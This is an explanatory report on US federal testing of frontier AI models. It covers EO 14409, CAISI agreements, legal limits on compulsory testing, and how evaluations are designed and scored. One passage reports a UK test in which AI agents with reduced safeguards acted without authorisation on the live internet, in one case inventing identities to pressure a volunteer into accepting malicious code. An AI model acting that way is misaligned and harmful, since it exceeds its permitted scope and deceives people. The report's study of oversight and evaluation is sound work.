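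Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, even though companies are legally free to refuse, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. If officials threatened to punish a company for refusing, it might have a constitutional claim. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials cannot coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress speech they dislike. The company would have to show that officials had threatened it rather than tried to persuade it, and that they did so to punish or suppress speech.

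### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further than Trump's order because it imposed a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do this. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers had to report their training activities, how they protected the training process and the model weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The Commerce Department could update the technical thresholds.

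The order required companies to give the government the results of relevant tests, but even this order did not make them submit to a federal test, hand over a model, or wait for permission to release it.

The legal basis was section 4555 of title 50, the part of the Defense Production Act on gathering information. It lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means to administer the act, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the AI reports quarterly.

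Critics objected that Congress had passed the act in 1950 to secure military production during the Korean War, and Biden was using it to supervise a commercial technology. They could also make a broader argument under the major questions doctrine, by which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a new power of great economic or political importance.

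Defenders could point out that the act expressly allows industry studies and defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. This is a good argument for surveying developers about what they are building and how they secure it. It is less convincing for a permanent system of safety reports, which looks more like ordinary regulation than a study of industrial capacity.

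The courts never decided the question. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its rule. A future president could try again if section 4555 is still in force, but it is among the parts of the act that expire unless Congress renews them. A government lawyer might stretch the section's mention of inspecting "property" to cover testing a model, but it would be much harder to read the section as allowing the government to block a release.

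### Protection for what companies hand over

A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model may also reveal how the model works, when it will come out and where its safeguards fail. Two general laws limit what the government can do with this information, whether or not the parties have signed a CRADA.

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. A company cannot sue under the act, but in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed companies to ask a court to stop an agency from making an unlawful disclosure.

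The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government has obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer therefore has a stronger claim to the exemption if it gets that promise in writing. Marking sensitive material as confidential also helps, because agencies must generally warn a company before they release material it has marked.

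These laws leave gaps. Exemption 4 may not cover a score that CAISI produces with its own test, because the government did not obtain that score from the developer. The five-year protection in section 3710a of the U.S. Code is therefore valuable. The government can also withhold properly classified results. But an agency cannot use a Freedom of Information Act exemption to withhold information from Congress. And because the Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal employees, an outside contractor who helps with a test may need to sign a separate nondisclosure agreement.

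A law against disclosing secrets does not necessarily stop CAISI from passing a finding to another agency that needs it for official work, and that agency might have power over the developer. For NIST's work on voluntary cybersecurity standards, Congress barred agencies from regulating companies on the basis of information those companies supply, but it did not put a similar rule in NIST's AI mandate. A developer worried about this has to negotiate limits on how the government uses its information, as well as on disclosure.

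### Constitutional limits on compulsory testing

If Congress required testing or approval, developers would probably challenge the law on First Amendment free-speech grounds. Their chances would depend heavily on whether the law required them to share information, submit to a test or obtain permission to release a model.

Federal appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption software online, the court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

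Developers could argue that model weights are a form of code, and that a model's answers reflect choices they made in training it. One reply is that people don't learn ideas by reading billions of weights, the way they can learn how a program works by reading its source code. Courts may also hesitate to treat a model's answers as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

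The kind of danger also affects how courts would treat a restriction. A hacking test measures what a model can do to a computer, which is close to the reasoning in *Corley*. A biological test often measures whether the model's words would help someone make a pathogen, so a restriction based on the result looks more like control over the content of speech, which courts examine more strictly. A compulsory version of the cyber threshold in EO 14409 might therefore be easier to defend than a rule on biological information, even if the biological danger were greater. The government could still successfully defend a biological rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups certain training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes.

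A duty to report also raises a First Amendment issue, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could make a similar objection if it had to publish its opinions about its model's risks.

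Confidential reports to an agency are easier to defend. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because only the commission would see them. Reports are also easier to defend if they state facts, such as how many steps of a simulated attack a model completed, and do not require the developer to endorse the government's view of how dangerous the model is.

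Compulsory approval would face the most difficult legal challenge. A prior restraint is a government act that stops speech before publication, and courts presume that such acts are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel used similar reasoning to rule against export licensing for encryption source code. The appeals court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is weak authority today.

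Supporters of mandatory approval can reply that the government already requires it for drugs and aircraft, and that a frontier model is also a product that can injure people who never chose to use it. The comparison works better for a company that sells access to a model on its own servers than for one that publishes weights, which looks more like publishing a document. Courts have also accepted some advance review of speech under strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and justify any ban, with prompt review by a court. An approval law with a short deadline and a fast appeal would have a better chance in court than one that let an agency delay a model indefinitely.

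Other parts of the Constitution would affect how the government obtained the model. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a business must usually have a chance to contest an inspection demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, which can include trade secrets. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could generally use secret data a pesticide maker had submitted to get permission to sell its product, if the company knew the terms beforehand. Congress could reduce the risk of a successful claim by stating clearly what the government may do with a model and its test results.

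Compulsory testing with confidential results would therefore be easier to defend than a rule requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model. Either would need a new act of Congress. The table shows what agencies can do under the law as of early December 2026.

| What an agency wants to do | Does present law allow it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test an unreleased model with the developer's consent | Yes | NIST's founding statute and AI mandate; a CRADA or other agreement |
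| Test a model already on the market without an agreement | Generally yes, subject to licence terms | NIST's research powers |
| Accept a developer's money to pay for testing staff | Yes, under a CRADA | 15 U.S.C. 3710a |
| Keep its own test results from the public | Often | Up to five years under a CRADA for commercially sensitive results; longer if classified |
| Disclose a developer's trade secrets | No, unless another law authorises it | Trade Secrets Act; 15 U.S.C. 3710a for work under a CRADA |
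| Require tests of models that the government buys | Yes, as a condition of purchase | Contract terms; section 1533 of the 2026 defence act for the Pentagon's major systems |
| Make developers report on large training runs | Uncertain; no such duty is in force | Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4555, if Congress has kept it in force |
| Make a developer hand over an unreleased model for testing | No general power | No statute requires it; EO 14409 offers only a voluntary framework |
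| Require approval before any frontier model's release | No | No statute requires it; section 3(c) of EO 14409 disclaims it; a new law would face First Amendment challenges |
| Restrict the export of a particular model | Possibly | Export-control law, which EO 14409 leaves unchanged |

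## How the government gets access to a model

No agency can demand an unreleased model, so the government gets one only when a developer chooses to provide it. The developer can do so under a testing agreement with CAISI or through the voluntary framework that Trump ordered in section 3 of EO 14409. It can use both for the same model, because CAISI tests for several kinds of danger, while the order's classified test measures only hacking ability.

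### Agreements with CAISI

The AI Safety Institute announced the oldest agreements, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. They gave the institute access to models before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, which is common for such documents. If so, either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking a contract.

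CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements. In May 2026 a Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", so they are still memoranda. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It did not specify in the announcement whether these were memoranda, CRADAs or something else, so outsiders cannot tell whether the five-year protection for confidential results applies.

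According to NIST, the main terms of the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do related research with the developer. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that the parties decide this for each test. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

In return, the developer learns about weaknesses it may have missed. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements as a result of CAISI's work with the UK AI Security Institute. Both companies also published their own accounts of the improvements. But NIST calls such changes voluntary, and nothing it has published suggests that a developer must fix what CAISI finds.

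NIST's May announcement did not include the text of any agreement, so outsiders don't know how much notice a developer gives before a launch, how long CAISI keeps access, or who decides whether to publish the results. A company that wants its own agreement would have to ask CAISI about its usual terms.

Neither announcement includes Meta or Nvidia, two large American developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists both among the companies developing frontier models, though behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, both attended a White House meeting on August 4 about the EO 14409 framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

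An agreement with CAISI does not give other agencies access to a model. In late April 2026, CAISI and the NSA had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, did not. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) called the arrangement a patchwork and reported that the White House was still negotiating for wider access. Trump's June order gave agencies a common procedure.

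### The procedure in EO 14409

The order sets out the basic steps. The administration finished a more detailed framework by the August deadline but has not published it, so the available details come from people who attended briefings.

A developer starts by asking the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. Companies want to know early so they can plan, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The NSA director then consults officials at the White House and CISA and makes the decision.

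The director needs evidence about the model to decide whether it is covered, but the White House's published text provides for government access only to covered models. A developer could supply that evidence by sharing its own test results or by letting CAISI test the model first. It might also run the government's benchmark itself. The White House described the benchmark as a process "against which industry may assess their models", although a company's staff would presumably need security clearances to use a classified test.

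Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objects that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA director's decision. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he argued that the decision relies on a benchmark that companies can neither see nor contest. He is right that the order does not require a developer's consent to a designation. The order also lets the government share its assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might never see the result. But his objection applies mainly to models already on the market, which the NSA can test as a customer. The NSA would have little evidence about an unreleased model without the developer's help.

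If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that receive it before general release. The developer and the government choose these partners together to help protect critical infrastructure, so banks and power companies are natural candidates. In practice, the partner lists now need government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

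Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August story on the framework, reports further conditions on the 30 days. The model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models." Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the phrase to mean the developer's staff. On that reading, a developer might have to work without its best model for a month, which could be expensive because AI companies use unreleased models in their own work. The condition would also give the government some influence over internal use, which Nolan notes many earlier proposals for AI oversight had left out.

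The framework also seems to define covered models differently from the order. The order covers a model if its hacking ability is above the NSA's threshold. According to Axios's sources, the framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The last two criteria are not clearly defined, and taken literally they could include a model that is poor at hacking but helpful to someone making a pathogen.

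The framework excludes open-weight models. The White House told developers this on August 4, the same day that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called for American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion makes little sense as a safety measure, since nobody can recall published weights. It fits better with the administration's wish to promote American open models, and with the procedure, which is designed for a period when only chosen partners have the model.

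Some companies that make open models are unhappy about being left out. Nolan reports a concern that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. An American developer of open models can still ask CAISI to test its models, because CAISI is industry's contact point for commercial AI systems in general.

It is unclear how often developers have used the new procedure. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", but he did not disclose whether any company had supplied an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Forlini reported that Google had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, but the framework was not yet complete then.

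### Changes from the May draft

The draft that Trump declined to sign in May had the same steps. Gizmodo published the full text in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. BGR identified two notable changes in the signed version. It cut the limit on government access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also requires the agencies designing the test and framework to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, whereas the draft named only the director.

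Both versions set a maximum period of access but no minimum. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the draft called for developers to submit models "at least 90 days" before release, but the leaked text reads "up to 90 days". A developer could therefore have offered two weeks under either version. The shorter limit still helps developers, because officials may come to treat the maximum as the normal period.

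### A worked timetable

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on March 31, 2027, and to release it to the public on May 12. The government can get access on March 1, 30 days before the partners do. The other dates in the table are only illustrations.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What EO 14409 provides |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | The developer asks whether its model is covered | No set date |
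| February 8 | The NSA director decides that it is | No deadline for the decision |
| February 22 | The developer and the government agree on how to protect the model | Protections, but no set date |
| March 1 | Government access can open | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| March 31 | Trusted partners receive the model | The 30 days count back from this date |
| May 12 | The developer releases the model to the public | No effect on the 30 days |

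Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* also counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners. Some news reports loosely describe the period as the 30 days before public release. A developer that followed those reports would count back from its public release on May 12 and give the government access on April 12, when its partners would already have had the model for 12 days.

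If the developer postpones the public release to June, the government's access can still open on March 1. If it supplies its partners on March 21 instead, access can open on February 19. The order does not specify when access opens if a developer releases a model to the public without supplying partners first. Counting back from the public release would be sensible in that case, because nobody outside the company and the government would have the model before then.

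Skadden advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release plans. The example suggests they may need longer, because the NSA director's decision and the talks about protections come first. If the director took until March 15 to decide, the developer would have to cut the government's access to 16 days or keep its partners waiting. To save time, the developer could start unclassified tests with CAISI in January, because CAISI's announced terms include no 30-day limit.

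### What the developer and the government have to settle

A model can be tested at different stages of training because developers save copies, called checkpoints, as they train it. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time for repairs, but the model may gain new abilities before launch. Axios reported that officials at the August meeting encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Testing a late version shows more accurately what partners will receive, but in the example, the developer would have six days to fix a serious flaw found on March 25. A developer with a CAISI agreement could offer CAISI an early checkpoint and later submit the nearly finished version for the 30-day review.

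The parties also have to decide where the model runs. In the simplest arrangement, testers send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). The developer keeps the weights and supplies the computing power. But the developer may see the requests, which is a problem if the test questions are classified. Testers also have to trust that they are reaching the agreed version of the model, and they can lose access for reasons unrelated to the test. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls.

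The alternative is to run a copy of the model inside a government facility. Testers can then keep their questions secret and, if the developer allows it, examine the model's internal workings. But the agency needs enough specialised chips to run a very large model, and someone could steal the model's weights, the developer's most valuable asset. As a compromise, the developer's engineers could install the model on isolated computers in a secure facility, so that neither the weights nor the questions leave the building. The classified cyber test probably needs some kind of secure installation.

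An agency that receives a model for testing may also want to use it in its own operations. The NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally in August, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Defense One. The agency was testing the defences of American military networks and studying whether the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. EO 14409 allows for restrictions on how the government uses a covered model, so a developer that wants its model tested but not used in operations should put that limit in writing. The developer may not get everything it asks for, since the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court after a dispute over the company's limits on military use.

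Testers need a version with reduced safeguards to measure a model's capabilities, and the version customers will use to test its safeguards. Those who want to do both should ask for both versions at the start. The developer can usually switch off classifiers without changing the model, but trained refusals are part of the weights, and removing them may require a specially trained version.

A model without safeguards can do harm during the test. For tests in July, the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access and turned off important cyber classifiers. Nextgov reported that the agents, which ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models, took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute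 found no resulting harm. Before a test with reduced safeguards, the parties should agree on whether the model can reach the internet and who will stop it if it leaves the test area.

The developer wants to protect its weights, methods and launch date. The government wants to protect its test questions, partly because of classified content and partly because a developer that saw them might train its next model on them, even by accident, which would make later scores meaningless. CAISI is looking for technical help with this problem, and NIST's *Announcement* describes a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computing between organisations. In principle, such software could run a private test on a private model and reveal only the score. Until such methods are ready for the largest models, the parties have to rely mainly on secure rooms, access logs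 and written promises.

Finally, the model may change after the test. A developer might train it further, connect it to new tools or let it work longer on each task, any of which could make it more capable. Adding a classifier would not change the model's underlying abilities, but it could make the earlier safeguard results out of date. The published order has no rule on retesting. If the developer retrained the model on March 20, officials would have 11 days to test the new version unless the developer postponed its release to partners.

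The parties can prepare for changes to the model by recording exactly which version the testers used and agreeing which changes require another test. For a small change, testers could repeat only the tasks it might affect. CAISI's agreements also let it assess models after release, so it can check a later version if the developer releases it first. But by then partners or the public may already be using it.

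### The order of American and British testing

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release with developers' consent. In April 2026 the NSA's British counterparts got access to Mythos Preview through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a story about the NSA's use of Mythos.

Anthropic did not give the institute a later restricted model, Mythos 5.1, before launching it on September 1. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

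On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official said the US goes first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

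The security argument has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software can do so for anyone who has it, so the US government has reason to want its own systems repaired first. But Britain is a close ally, and its institute has a much larger budget than CAISI and had already worked with it to find security problems at both companies. Making the institute wait could deprive a developer of useful findings while there is still time to change the model.

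The effect so far seems limited. According to Politico, Anthropic appears to have complied with the request for Mythos 5.1, though the company declined to comment. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The British institute did, however, test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, published before the White House request became public, suggested that Anthropic's decision might be a one-off rather than a policy. The official's remark to Politico suggests that there is a policy. The GPT-6 Astra test is consistent with a policy of American testing first if US agencies had already finished their own tests.

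The request is not a legal order, but the companies have reason to take it seriously. Stan notes that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The unpublished framework could also affect when British testers get a model. In August, reporters could not establish whether foreign governments can be trusted partners (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments as unresolved. If the British institute can qualify, it could receive the model in the worked example on March 31 with the other partners. Otherwise it might have to wait until the public release on May 12, unless the developer chose to share it sooner.

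## How a test is designed and run

Once evaluators have access to a model, they have to turn a general worry, such as whether it could help hackers, into something they can measure. No law specifies how federal agencies should do this. CAISI and other parts of NIST have published guidance, but it is voluntary and most of it is still in draft.

The main guide to procedure is the draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and an automated evaluation uses software to give the tasks to a model and score its answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three main parts cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI drew on its own tests of frontier models to write the draft, and intends it mainly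 for technical staff at companies and outside evaluators. CAISI's list of updates on the NIST website doesn't include a final version.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* | How developers can limit deliberate misuse | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* | How to run a benchmark test | Initial public draft, January 2026; comments closed March 31 |
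| AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* | How to analyse the results | Published report, February 2026 |
| AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework | Testing and evaluating AI systems | Initial public draft from NIST, August 2026; comments closed October 6 |
| SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* | How to measure the help a model gives its user | Initial public draft from NIST, November 2026; comments open until February 22, 2027 |

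CAISI also takes part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which issued its own advice on automated evaluations in July (NAAIMES, 2026). The advice does not cover how to build a new evaluation, interpret the results or test safeguards, so evaluators still have to use their own judgement for much of the work.

### Naming the risk and the decision

A test is most useful when somebody has a decision to make and knows which results would change it. For example, a developer may be deciding whether to release a model to everyone or only to security companies. A test for that decision needs a specific question, such as "Can the model, working alone, take over the network of a small company with no security staff?" Evaluators can build such a network and see whether the model succeeds. "How good is the model at hacking?" is too vague to help the developer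 decide.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators first specify the harmful outcome, the threshold for concern, the attacker and the tools the attacker already has. They should then identify the obstacle the model would remove and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. This approach focuses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do. CSIS notes that it resembles the approach in AI 800-1, listed in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024).

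A test's result depends heavily on what evaluators compare the model with. If they compare each new model only with the previous one, small increases in risk could add up to a serious danger without any single test causing alarm. A fixed baseline, such as ordinary internet search, avoids this problem, but it is less useful for deciding whether to withhold a model when customers can already buy similar ones.

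Evaluators should write down the threshold before they run the test, so that they can't choose one afterwards to suit the result. They should also define precisely what they are measuring. According to NIST, many evaluations don't, and even more fail to show that the measurement is valid.

### Tasks for cyber, biological and chemical risks

Cyber tests are the easiest to make realistic, because evaluators can let a model attack computers they own. In a short task, the model might look for a flaw in a program or recover a hidden piece of text that proves it broke in. Longer tasks use simulated networks, such as the one the UK AI Security Institute built for a 32-step attack. Software can usually confirm whether the attack worked. Accounting for the defenders on a real network is harder, so evaluators who want a realistic result should add monitoring software and count the alarms the model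 sets off.

In biology, evaluators can't safely ask anyone to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use substitutes. These include written questions, descriptions of failed experiments for the model to diagnose, and studies in which people attempt harmless tasks with and without a model's help.

The human studies have produced different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet on several biology benchmarks. The novices with models generally did better, and their advantage often grew the longer they spent on a task, according to a summary by Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and other researchers. Nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive information, despite the models' safeguards.

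*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 that found no such advantage. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without a language model on tasks that together resembled a procedure for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) completed the procedure, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. A rough 95% interval for the model's effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better.

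The two studies measured different things. Someone can correctly answer a question about a laboratory method but lack the manual skill to carry it out, so written tests alone may exaggerate what a novice could do. But the laboratory trial used older models, from mid-2025, and its results don't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

Chemical tests also rely on questions and expert judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong post *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* points out that a pathogen can spread through a population, while the harm from a chemical is more limited by the amount produced and released. A chemical evaluation should therefore consider whether a model helps make large amounts of a chemical, whereas in biology a single successful sample could be enough to cause a disaster.

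### DualChem, a chemistry benchmark

Scale AI, which develops tests for companies and governments, built the DualChem benchmark with CAISI's help and released it on October 28, 2026, under a CRADA from February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The release came 20 months after the agreement, so the government may have to start long before it needs a benchmark for a new danger.

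The benchmark described in *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) has 600 questions on molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Most earlier safety benchmarks used openly harmful requests.

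Scale AI tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best models reached about 67%. The company also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32% to 48% with a model's help but remained far below those of the best models. In the biology study, too, the best model working alone often beat non-experts using models. A human study therefore partly measures how well the participants use the model, and a more skilled user might get more help from it.

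DualChem also measures how models respond to risk. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway, and their ratings of the risk's severity agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Answering doesn't necessarily mean that the safeguards failed, because a chemistry student might ask the same question for a good reason, and a model that refused every ambiguous request would be of little use to chemists. The results are better evidence that models assess risk poorly than that they should have refused a particular share of the questions.

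### Keeping test data secret

Scale AI withheld DualChem's questions from public release so that models could not learn the answers in training.

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July to address the same concern. Organisations can submit private datasets with a task for each, or submit models for testing. NIST runs the models on data that their developers have not seen. AITE started with the three tests below and results from a single model (NIST, 2026). The numbers of trials come from NIST's *AITE Overview*, and the tasks and scoring from NIST's *AITE Test Results*.

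| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Dot Control | Judge from an image whether a tiny electronic device shows two quantum dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error against experts' labels |
| Human Genome Variant Curation | Decide whether a set of genetic variants in an image is correct | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates |
| Public Safety Visual Event Recognition | Decide from three video frames whether a public safety event is happening | 3,000 | Weighted combination of false alarms and missed events |

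None of these tests measures a danger to national security, but the method would suit tests that do. The video test is a useful model for scoring because missing a real emergency may be much worse than raising a false alarm, and evaluators who look for dangerous abilities must also decide how to weigh misses against false alarms.

The programme is small so far. NIST intends to expand it to hundreds of tasks and datasets, but has set no dates for most of the expansion. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a result on one of the present tasks may not carry over to new data. NIST also publishes every submitted model's results with the organisation's name, so a developer that wants a confidential test of an unreleased model would be better served by an agreement with CAISI.

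### Setting up the model

Evaluators next decide what the model can use. For a hacking test, they might give it a command line, security tools and somewhere to keep notes. They also need software that passes the result of each action back to the model so that it can plan the next one. They record the model's version, its settings and which safeguards are active, so that others can repeat the test.

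The token budget can affect both a test's score and its cost. The UK AI Security Institute allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its network attack test. If CAISI allowed the same for five attempts at each of 200 tasks, the test could use 100 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $500,000, or about 5% of CAISI's yearly budget, unless the developer supplied the computing. Evaluators might therefore reserve large token budgets for a few long tasks and use smaller ones for the rest.

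The test computers also need protection from the model. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's network access and assuming that it will often find weaknesses in the test system. Before the main run, evaluators should try a few tasks themselves to make sure the tools work and each task has a solution.

### Running and grading repeated attempts

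Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may fail a task once and succeed the next time. One attempt per task gives a reasonable estimate of how often the model succeeds overall, but a poor estimate of how often it succeeds at any particular task.

Repeated attempts also matter because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, its chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore about 64%.

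That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same 5% chance of success. A model that can always break into one of 20 systems and never into the other 19 would also average 5%, but 20 more attempts at any of those 19 would all fail. Real attempts can also alert a defender, who might block the attacker before the twentieth.

Failure in every attempt can still be weak evidence of safety. If a model fails 20 independent attempts, its true chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% upper confidence limit. To rule out a chance above 1% with the same confidence, evaluators would need about 300 straight failures.

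Grading is simple when software can check whether a model obtained a hidden file. Free-text answers about biology or chemistry need an expert or an automated judge, usually another language model with written scoring instructions. Experts are expensive, and some may need security clearances. Automated judges are cheap, but *SciHazard* (2026) argues that they lack expertise in hazardous science and rely on superficial features. The paper promotes its own scoring method, so its comparison warrants some caution. Evaluators can check any judge by asking experts to grade a random sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's scores.

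Partial scores can also be informative for long tasks. A model that completes 30 steps of a 32-step attack fails the task, but it is much closer to success than one that stops at the second step. A person could perhaps supply the two missing steps.

### How certain a score is

Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 hacking tasks, or 60%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary between samples of similar tasks, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from about 53% to 67%.

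A second model solves 104 of 200 similar tasks in a separate run, or 52%. Its score is 8 points lower than the first model's, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18 points. Because the interval includes zero, evaluators can't confidently say that the first model is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, they would need to test each model on about 600 tasks.

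Testers can get a clearer answer by giving both models the same tasks. Suppose both solve 96 of the 200, only the first solves another 24, and only the second solves another 8. The totals are still 120 and 104, but the interval for the difference narrows to about 3 to 13 points, because differences in difficulty between two sets of tasks no longer affect the comparison. The whole interval is above zero, so the first model is ahead on tasks of this kind.

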